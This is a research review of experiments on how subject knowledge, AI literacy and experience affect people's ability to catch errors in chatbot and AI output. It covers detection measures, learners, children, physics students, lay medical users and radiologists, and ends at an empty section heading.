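# Who Catches AI Mistakes: Subject Knowledge, AI Literacy and Users' Ability to Detect Errors

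## What counts as catching an AI error, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots answer questions, summarise documents and describe medical scans, and their wrong statements read as fluently as their correct ones. Developers have made errors rarer but have not eliminated them, so hospitals, firms and private users still depend on people to read the output and spot mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for this kind of human oversight in high-risk settings. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people catch AI errors and who does it best, and the results depend a good deal on what each experiment counts as catching an error.

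A medical case shows how hard it can be to catch an AI error. In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a collection of AI models for medical work. The research paper presenting it included the system's finding of an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an old stroke, on a head CT scan. The brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, learning and emotion, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. Doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently. *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (The Verge, 2025) reports that the paper's more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication all missed the mistake. Bryan Moore, a neurologist with expertise in AI, caught it.

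To notice the error, a reader had to know both anatomical names and read the phrase closely enough to see that it matched neither. Some of the authors and reviewers presumably knew the anatomy, so knowledge alone was not enough. A reader who understood language models but did not know anatomy might have known that such systems can fuse two familiar terms into a new one. However, nothing on the page would have distinguished this phrase from the genuine medical terms around it.

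### Subject knowledge, AI literacy, education and frequency of use

Four traits come up repeatedly as candidates for what makes a person good at this, and studies often let one stand in for another.

Domain knowledge, or subject knowledge, is what a person knows about the subject of the AI's answer. Researchers usually infer it from a profession, a qualification or years of experience, but a short test is more reliable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with 24 undergraduates, began with a five-question multiple-choice quiz on the theory of machine learning. The quiz was scored by the number of correct answers and by the Brier score, which also reflects how sure each student was. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a person gives each option and the truth. It runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence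 in a wrong one. Although 21 of the 24 students had taken or were taking an introductory course in the subject, the quiz showed that most of the group were non-experts, so course enrolment would have been a poor measure of their knowledge.

AI literacy is what a person knows about how AI systems work, what they do well and how they fail. It includes knowing that AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy, even when they succeed at tasks people find hard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this performance "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*. Early in 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Someone unaware of this may assume that a system that answers a hard question correctly will also get the easy ones right.

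Researchers measure AI literacy by self-rating or by test. A self-rating asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I can judge when a chatbot is unreliable". A test asks questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a chatbot looks up every fact in a database before it writes. Self-ratings cost less, but they measure confidence as well as knowledge, so people who overestimate themselves score as literate. Self-ratings are the norm. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that researchers mostly measure users' skill with AI systems as a fixed self-report.

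General education is the level of schooling a person has reached, whatever the subject. In most studies, researchers ask about it along with age and gender but make little use of the answers. Frequency of use is how often a person works with AI systems. Researchers can take it from usage logs but more often ask participants, and the wording of the question affects what they measure. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked participants how familiar they were with AI applications, but a person can be familiar with a tool through daily use, study or both.

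These traits tend to occur together. A radiologist has a long education, knows anatomy and may well read AI output every working day, so comparing radiologists with the general public varies three traits at once. Moore had training in neurology and expertise in AI, so we can't tell which helped him catch the error. Which trait a test measures also depends on the task. The quiz in *Invisible Saboteurs* measured domain knowledge because the task was about machine learning. The same five questions would have measured AI literacy if given to doctors about to read AI-written diagnoses. To separate the traits, a study has to measure each of them in the same people, or recruit groups that differ in one and match on the others.

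### From doubt to a changed decision

To catch an error, a reader notices that something is off, identifies what is wrong, works out the right answer, and acts on it, but the reader can stop after any of these steps. Google's handling of Moore's message shows that people can know the right answer without fully acting on it. Staff changed "basilar" to "basal" in the company's blog post without saying so, then later restored "basilar" with a caption that called it a common mis-transcription. The error was still in the research paper when The Verge published its report in 2025.

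*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a small pretest that illustrates the gap between noticing an error and identifying it. A programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification containing three deliberate mistakes, with no hint that the mistakes had been planted. All three readers objected to the ethical problem, which was a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out. Only the programmer saw a security hole that could let an attacker insert commands into a database. The third mistake was a contradiction about whether the system should process data in real time or in batches. The programmer raised a concern about that part of the design without naming the contradiction, and the researchers scored this as a partial detection. A stricter rule would have counted it as a miss, and a looser one would have counted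 it as a catch. Three readers are too few to establish a pattern, but the same scoring problem can arise in any study of error detection.

A visit to a search engine cannot count as noticing an error, because checking an answer is often a habit rather than a sign of doubt. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers and used a browser extension to log every web page they opened. Some participants checked every answer, while others checked none. Their existing views of chatbots explained the decision to check better than the properties of the answers did.

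Experiments also differ in whether participants only judge an answer or also have to choose one. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, showed people problems with ready-made answers and asked only whether each answer was correct. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs €0.10, but it costs €0.05. A participant who rejects €0.10 gets full credit in this design, even without knowing the right price. In the multiple-choice task of Yazan and colleagues, a participant could reject the chatbot's wrong option and then pick another wrong one. The experiment recorded agreement with the chatbot and accuracy separately, which helps because such a participant has detected the error but still answered incorrectly.

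### Planted errors and natural errors

Researchers can count missed errors only if they know which answers are wrong, so most experimenters plant errors in the AI's output on purpose. Yazan and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong chatbot answer to each of their six questions and randomly chose which three questions would come with wrong answers for each participant. Because each question had a wrong answer for some people and a right one for others, its difficulty could not explain a difference in how they treated the two versions. Planting errors also lets researchers control how often they occur. For an image-sorting task, Peters and Scharlau built a simulated AI that did not actually sort images. They set its advice to be right with a probability of 90%, lowered that to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of trials, and returned it to 90%, to see how people responded as the advice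 got worse.

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than those AI systems make. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reduces this problem by copying known failures of AI data analysis, such as skipping a filter or misinterpreting the result of a correct computation. A realistic error rate is harder to achieve. Someone who gets three wrong answers out of six has good reason to become wary, while a user of a strong chatbot may go a long time between errors and become less careful.

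Using a simulated AI can also distort the choice of participants. Peters and Scharlau excluded current and former computer science students from their laboratory experiments, reasoning that they were less likely to believe the cover story. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removes many of the people whose AI literacy researchers would want to study. Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI.

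Natural errors, which a working system makes unprompted, avoid the objection that they are artificial, but they can be hard to score. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how the chatbot LeChat answered a question about refunds for a bus journey. The chatbot used the rules for flights, falsely stated that passengers could get a full refund if they asked before departure, offered refund options unrelated to the delay in question, and gave the wrong phone number for the bus company. An attentive reader can see that flight rules do not belong in the answer. Catching the false refund rule requires some knowledge of the company's terms, and catching the wrong number requires checking its website. A reader who objects to the flight rules but then dials the number has caught one error and missed another, and researchers have to decide how to score that.

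Researchers who study natural errors must also determine what is correct themselves, and experts may disagree. Google maintained that "basilar" was a misspelling that didn't change the report's meaning, while Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, called errors of this sort "super dangerous". Planted errors are less open to dispute, though the correct answers can still change. Yazan and colleagues used a question about which country has the most forest per inhabitant. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment but became Guyana soon after.

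The hardest problem with natural errors is that good systems make few of them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a real model's own mistakes, and in only 48 of 736 decisions had the doctor started out right when the model was wrong. One compromise is to show real errors more often than they occur. For *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues trained a program to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. It was 86% accurate, but they chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

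### Detection rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

With a reliable answer key, researchers can use two rates to measure how well a person judges AI answers. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the person identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the person identifies as wrong. Both rates are needed, because someone who calls every answer wrong has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every correct answer.

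Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, combines the two figures, and Langer and colleagues apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this application the theory supposes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap, because some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reader flags an answer when the suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that right answers arouse, counted in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. Both follow from the two rates:

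d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the person flags right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means that they flag readily. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

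Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 AI answers, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A flags 14 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. Reviewer B flags 6 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| False alarm rate | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Correct judgements overall | 70 of 100 (70%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
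| Discrimination, d′ | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1.08 |

B has clearly higher overall accuracy than A but misses 14 of the 20 errors. Their d′ values are nearly the same, so they are about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones. They differ in how readily they flag an answer as wrong. If A became as reluctant to flag answers as B, with a false alarm rate of 5%, A's d′ implies a detection rate of about 28%, or five to six of the 20 errors, nearly the same as B's.

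An employer's choice between the two should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches eight more errors than B but raises 20 more false alarms, so A is the better choice when a missed error does more than two and a half times the harm of a false alarm. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a work on visual perception, explains that people can adjust their criterion in response to such consequences. Setting the criterion more carefully does not improve discrimination.

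Overall accuracy also depends on how many errors the material contains. A third reviewer who flagged nothing would score 80% on these 100 answers, ahead of A, without catching a single error. If half of the answers had been wrong, A would still have scored 70%, but B would have dropped to 62.5%. Their ranking would have reversed even though neither reviewer had changed. If a study reports accuracy without the two rates, readers can't tell whether a reviewer is vigilant or trusting.

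Published d′ figures also need careful reading. The function z has no finite value at rates of 0% or 100%, so researchers such as Peters and Scharlau first add 0.5 to every count. This matters when there are few planted errors, because a person who catches five out of five enters the formula with a detection rate of 92%. The labels can also be swapped. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* treats true information as the signal, so a "false alarm" is a falsehood that someone believes, which would be a miss in the example above. d′ may also describe a different judgement. Peters and Scharlau used it to measure how well people sorted the images with the AI's help, and they inferred whether people had followed the advice from how d′ changed when the advice was wrong.

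### Following advice and resisting it

Suspicion and detection are easy to confuse because both can lead a user to reject an AI's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. A neurologist who passes over the term "basilar ganglia" because the system is usually right may well be showing automation bias, but a patient who accepts the term because they don't know any anatomy is not. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated system's output even when following it would give better results. Research reviewed by Fabio and colleagues has found that people become less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, but also that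 they sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's.

In the terms used for the two reviewers, automation bias acts like a high criterion for flagging errors and algorithm aversion like a low one. Neither determines how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. For example, participants in a study by Fabio and colleagues accepted 68.0% of answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer", although the researchers had written all the answers in advance. On the trick problems, where some answers were right and some wrong, the label made no detectable difference to how well people told them apart. The extra acceptance came mainly from simple sums, where every answer was correct, so more trust produced more correct judgements on the sums without detectably improving people's ability to spot mistakes.

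Several common measures record how far AI advice moves people, and they rise just as much when people follow bad advice as when they follow good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use a third measure, the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's.

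Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that takes correctness into account. A participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Cases where the first answer and the advice agree drop out, since nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. From the remaining cases come two ratios:

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

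Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who never changes an answer scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance, and someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores the reverse, so both scores need to be reported. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 30%. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 70% of the cases where it was right, which looks much more like stubbornness than detection. Participants who also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict did somewhat better, keeping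 their own answer in 69% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 61% of the cases where it was right.

Relative self-reliance covers only AI errors on questions that the person had already answered correctly, so it measures whether people keep their correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. It misses cases where someone had no answer in mind but noticed that the AI's was wrong. The method also requires people to record their own answer first, which chatbot users seldom do and which may make people read the AI's advice more critically than they otherwise would.

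The first answer does help show where a correct final answer came from. Specialists who work with an AI may finish with more correct answers than lay people only because they would have got more right without it, even if they accept wrong advice just as readily. Judged by final accuracy alone, they would seem better at catching errors whether or not they were. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported final accuracy, most of them alongside finer measures. But 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so even the experiments with suitable measures could seldom compare people who knew the subject with people who did not.

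## How often do learners and lay users catch AI errors?

People who ask a chatbot to explain a subject usually don't know it well, so learners often have to judge AI answers with little subject knowledge. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how well learners catch a chatbot's errors when they have both the means and a reason to check. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics in a learning environment like the online course platform Coursera, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying.

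According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot whenever they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every chatbot response let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

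On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed errors without pressing the button, so the true detection rate could be higher than 15%. The practice scores suggest this was fairly rare, because learners who silently spotted the errors and found the right answers elsewhere should have scored nearly as well as the comparison group. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign people to conditions entirely at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the gap in scores, but only large differences could explain most of it. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that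 they could succeed at the subject.

The chatbot's errors lowered practice scores more for people who knew less statistics beforehand. This is consistent with novices detecting fewer errors, but people who already know the material can also score well by ignoring the chatbot. The results on error reporting concerned traits other than statistics knowledge. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors, and people who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors correctly.

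Learners can also miss errors that nobody planted. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) describes trials of SAM, an AI tutor that answered questions about lectures. Most participants said they had noticed no wrong answers, and none pointed out an error in their messages to the tutor. Two machine learning experts later judged 97.6% of the answers factually correct. As the paper acknowledges, most of the lecture material was new to the participants, so they were poorly placed to recognise the few errors.

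### Conflict with what the reader already believes

Surveys and interviews with the statistics learners suggest a reason for the low reporting rate. Li told Stevens News that many participants used their existing knowledge to decide whether to check an answer. They compared the chatbot's answer with what they already believed and saw a reason to check it only if they noticed a conflict.

People who know a subject can efficiently judge a chatbot's answer by whether it clashes with what they already believe, because a clash usually means that the chatbot is wrong. Novices may notice no clash only because they have no beliefs about the matter. To people with a misconception, a correct answer will look wrong.

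| What the reader believes | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Conflict, so a good chance of catching the error | No conflict, so the reader accepts the answer |
| Nothing on this point | No conflict, so the error passes | No conflict, so the reader accepts the answer |
| A wrong answer | No conflict if the AI made the same mistake; conflict if it made a different one | Conflict, so the reader may reject a correct answer |

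In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe a case in which engineering students and an AI made the same mistake. The researchers gave 30 students on a power systems course at the Georgia Institute of Technology a flawed solution by ChatGPT o1 and told them to find, explain and correct its errors. The problem was to choose components for a circuit whose load drew a varying amount of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The source had to supply as little of it as possible in the worst case. ChatGPT's design cancelled the reactive power completely at the two ends of the load's range, which left a worst case of 48 units in the middle. The best design cancels it a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, which halves the worst case to 24. ChatGPT also misstated how its own design would perform and falsely claimed that no better one was possible.

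Although the students knew there were errors, only 37% found all three, and 23% found none. One student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, which is a sensible way to check an AI, but got the same wrong answer and then didn't know how to proceed.

Readers can catch some errors without a prior belief about the subject. ChatGPT's misstatement about its own design contradicted the switching rule it had just given, so a student could have found the error by working through the numbers in the solution. That still takes some skill in the subject, and the reader needs a reason to check.

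### Children who answered before the robot did

The best test of the conflict explanation took place in a primary school in Hatfield, England. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues brought a talking robot called Pepper into lessons with 77 children aged roughly seven to eleven. Each child wrote down answers to 20 mathematics questions from the Year 3 curriculum. After each one, the robot gave an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the child rated it on a row of five faces running from wrong to right. Half of the robot's answers were fully correct, and the rest were wrong or partly correct. A partly correct answer usually had the right result but a faulty explanation.

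The children rejected 72% of the wrong answers, while the statistics learners reported only 15% of the errors. The children had several advantages. They had to rate every answer, whereas the statistics learners had to decide for themselves when to press a button to report an error. The robot apologised after each mistake and read out the correct answer, so the children soon learned that it was often wrong. Above all, each child had just written down an answer to compare with the robot's.

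Helal and colleagues also split the ratings by whether the child's own answer was right. Their counts below are for the robot's fully right and fully wrong answers, and d′ (the measure of discrimination) is calculated from them. Undecided ratings count as not rejecting the robot's answer.

| | Child's own answer was right | Child's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot's wrong answers | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
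| Rejected the robot's right answers | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Children who answered a question correctly caught the robot's errors more often than children who answered incorrectly, by 17 percentage points. The difference in false alarms was much larger. Children who had made a mistake rejected the robot's right answers about ten times as often as the others did, as one would expect if they were comparing the robot's answer with their own. This would also explain how they caught 64% of the robot's errors without knowing the correct answer. A child's wrong answer will often differ from the robot's wrong answer, and the child may reject the robot's answer because of that difference, not because they know it is wrong.

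The partly correct answers fit the same pattern. Children who had got the question right accepted 109 of 177 such answers and rejected only 32. Most of them seem to have accepted the faulty explanation when the robot's result matched their own.

Children did not always reject an answer that conflicted with their own, however. When the child was wrong and the robot right, the children accepted the robot's answer in 101 of 248 cases. Some may have recognised the right answer once they saw it, and others may have deferred to the robot or followed their classmates, since up to 20 children took part together. Today's AI models rarely fail at primary school arithmetic, but the comparison between children who knew the answer and children who didn't does not depend on how good the model is.

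### Physics students on familiar and unfamiliar ground

University students' ability to catch errors also depends on what they know. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) surveyed 102 first- and second-year physics students at the University of Göttingen in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The students were given three questions, each with four answers. The researchers labelled all the answers as ChatGPT's, but had written one answer to each question themselves. The other three answers to each question did come from ChatGPT, and all of them were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

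Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam. They then rated the scientific accuracy of each answer. Dahlkemper and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the three ChatGPT answers from the rating of the correct one. A student who distrusted ChatGPT altogether would have marked down all four, so this gap reflects how well students told the correct answer from the others more than it reflects general suspicion.

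The first question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder would reach the bottom of a slope first, and most of the students had seen it in an exercise a few weeks earlier. Students who expected a higher exam score saw a larger gap between the correct answer and the others. The pattern was similar but weaker for the second question, which applied recent course material on waves. The third question was unfamiliar to most students, and their expected scores made no detectable difference to the gap they saw.

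The third question concerned scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. When someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle because friction with the bottom of the glass sets up a secondary flow that carries them inward along the bottom. One incorrect ChatGPT answer was that a "buoyancy effect" lifted the scraps and that they settled in the middle through a natural balancing of the currents. The students rated this answer almost as accurate as the correct solution. The paper's abstract describes the two as equally rated, but a direct comparison found the correct solution slightly ahead. The buoyancy explanation sounds like physics, and a student who has never heard of secondary flow holds no belief that contradicts it.

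Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude that students can judge such answers adequately within the limits of their prior knowledge. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the students estimated their own knowledge and never had to solve the problems. The study also used only three questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from that of one unusually plausible wrong answer.

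Even students with a physics background can miss AI errors when the problems are hard enough. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) had 27 such students use ChatGPT on four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Students could mark each ChatGPT answer as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists judged the same answers. The students accepted 57% of the wrong answers as correct, though this figure fits the paper's other totals only if it excludes answers they marked as neutral. They also accepted 91% of the correct answers, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their final solutions averaged about one point out of 12.

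### Knowing a topic and feeling familiar with it

The conflict explanation depends on people's actual knowledge, which may differ from their own estimate of it. Krupp and colleagues gave their students a 17-question physics test before the main task. Among those who used ChatGPT, students with higher scores on this test tended to have higher final scores, but self-rated physics knowledge showed no such correlation. The pattern was reversed among 12 students who used a search engine, so the result needs to be replicated in larger groups.

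A larger experiment suggests that feeling familiar with a topic can make people less likely to catch a chatbot's errors. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people right and wrong chatbot answers to factual questions, and asked them after each question how familiar they were with its topic. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in familiarity was associated with about 50% higher odds of agreeing with it and about a third lower odds of answering correctly. When the chatbot was right, people who felt more familiar with the topic did better, so familiarity was associated with accepting the chatbot's answer in both cases.

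One possible explanation is that people who know a topic vaguely mistake their recognition of a plausible answer for knowledge. The questions suited this kind of mistake. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. The question was about an individual animal, and the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Many people know that mosquitoes kill more humans than tigers do, and they could have taken that fact as confirmation of the chatbot's answer.

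The direction of causation is uncertain because participants rated their familiarity with the topic only after reading the chatbot's answer and choosing their own. Reading and accepting a fluent explanation may have made the topic feel more familiar. Either way, researchers who use self-rated familiarity to measure domain knowledge could conclude that knowledge makes people worse at catching errors.

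### Lay users and medical advice

Most adults have some beliefs about common illnesses, so lay users reading medical advice are seldom complete novices. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. For each complaint, two replies were accurate and one was inaccurate. Participants rated how much they agreed that the advice was accurate.

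| Complaint | Judged the inaccurate advice inaccurate | Judged it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 21.7% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 17.4% |

Across the five complaints, participants recognised 58% of the inaccurate replies as inaccurate, accepted 23% and were neutral about the rest. They wrongly judged 14% of the accurate replies to be inaccurate. Overall, they could clearly tell good advice from bad, but they often failed to identify bad advice.

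The differences between complaints are harder to explain. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people detect false reassurance more easily when they know a condition is dangerous, as with chest pain or a feverish child. Their figures support this for the fever but not for chest pain, which tied for the lowest detection rate. The wording of the replies may also have made a difference. The inaccurate heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", which conflicts with almost anything a reader has heard about the condition. The headache reply said the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. That is sound advice for many headaches, so a reader would have to know that disturbed vision can be a warning sign to notice the error.

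Participants may also have become warier as they went along. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, and the two inaccurate replies with the highest detection rates were the last two. Some of the replies may also be mislabelled, because the researchers labelled them without having a clinician check them.

Self-rated health literacy had no detectable association with trust in the advice, but it could still affect error detection. The statistical model estimated each person's average trust across accurate and inaccurate replies. If knowledgeable readers trusted accurate replies more and inaccurate ones less, the two differences could cancel out in that average.

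### How students say they spot errors

Experiments record whether people catch errors, but often not how. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they detect "hallucinations", the common term for content that an AI has made up or got wrong. Students described judging the answer directly in 54% of the usable comments and some form of checking in the other 46%.

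Nearly half of the comments about direct judgement described an answer that looked illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, which is how people experience the conflict mechanism. One student described noticing an answer far from the expected one "even though you don't know how to solve it", which suggests that a rough expectation is sometimes enough to spot an error. Someone who can't do a calculation may still know that the result should be positive or that a bridge can't weigh 3 kilograms. Other students looked for signs that have little to do with the subject, such as answers that were too long, too general or without sources, but a fluent, well-organised wrong answer would pass those tests.

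About 70% of the comments on checking mentioned using something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or the result of running the AI's code. The other 30% described going back to the same model, for instance by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed. Repeating a question can expose a guess, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear reliable.

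The students could describe only the errors they noticed, so their accounts don't show how they missed others. A student who mentions checking may also do it only occasionally. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test how many errors any of these methods caught.

### Does subject knowledge cause detection?

People who know more about a subject may catch more errors for reasons other than that knowledge. They may reason better in general, concentrate harder or be more willing to look things up. If those traits fully explained the difference, teaching people the subject would not make them better at catching errors.

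Greater suspicion is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, because children who had answered a question correctly rejected more of the robot's wrong answers but far fewer of its right ones. General ability could still explain the pattern, since children who are good at mathematics supplied more of the ratings that followed a correct answer. Question difficulty could also contribute, because questions that are easier to solve are also easier to check. Each child rated 20 answers, so Helal and colleagues could have compared each child's judgements on questions they got right with the same child's judgements on questions they got wrong, but they pooled the ratings of all the children.

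Effort does not seem to fully make up for a lack of knowledge. The statistics learners had a textbook, the internet and a bonus, but still reported few errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the number of ordinary web pages a person visited did not predict their accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose questions with misleading search results, so checking may well help more on other questions. Even then, a person needs some knowledge to recognise which source is right.

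Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, came closer to a controlled test. They randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve mathematics problems to one of four groups. Three groups received AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners who had scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. Random assignment means that this was not because stronger learners happened to receive worse feedback. But the researchers did not randomly assign prior knowledge, so a high score could still reflect ability or diligence.

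Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who received none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. The statistics learners could turn to the chatbot before forming their own view, but feedback usually comes after an attempt, when the learner already has an answer it can contradict.

Li advises teachers to consider holding chatbots back until students have learned the basics. This would improve detection only if the knowledge itself helps students catch errors. Researchers could test that by teaching the topic to a randomly chosen half of a group and then giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers. So far, Li's team has instead tested changes to the chatbot that might help learners who don't yet have the knowledge (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of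 Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*).

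## How much does professional expertise help?

Professionals have the subject knowledge that most of the learners lacked, and many of them read AI output as part of their job. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far that knowledge protects them from AI mistakes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating every time. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

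| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

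The experts did better because they were better at choosing when to overrule the AI, not because they were more suspicious of it. Both groups were about equally willing to overrule it, with the very experienced radiologists departing from 18% of the correct suggestions and the inexperienced ones from 20%. If every correct rating given against a wrong suggestion counts as a detection, d′ (the measure of discrimination) is about 0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values may be higher, because this count leaves out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category.

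Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested a category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. A rating that is too high can lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

The large differences between the table's two columns do not show how much harm the AI did, because Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, and did not compare reading with and without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway.

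The set-up was also artificial. The AI was simulated, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real product. The run of 10 correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time. A real system with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust within weeks, but the radiologists had only 40 mammograms to discover how unreliable it was. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) included the experiment among nine key studies and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting that harm is.

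### The same scans with and without AI

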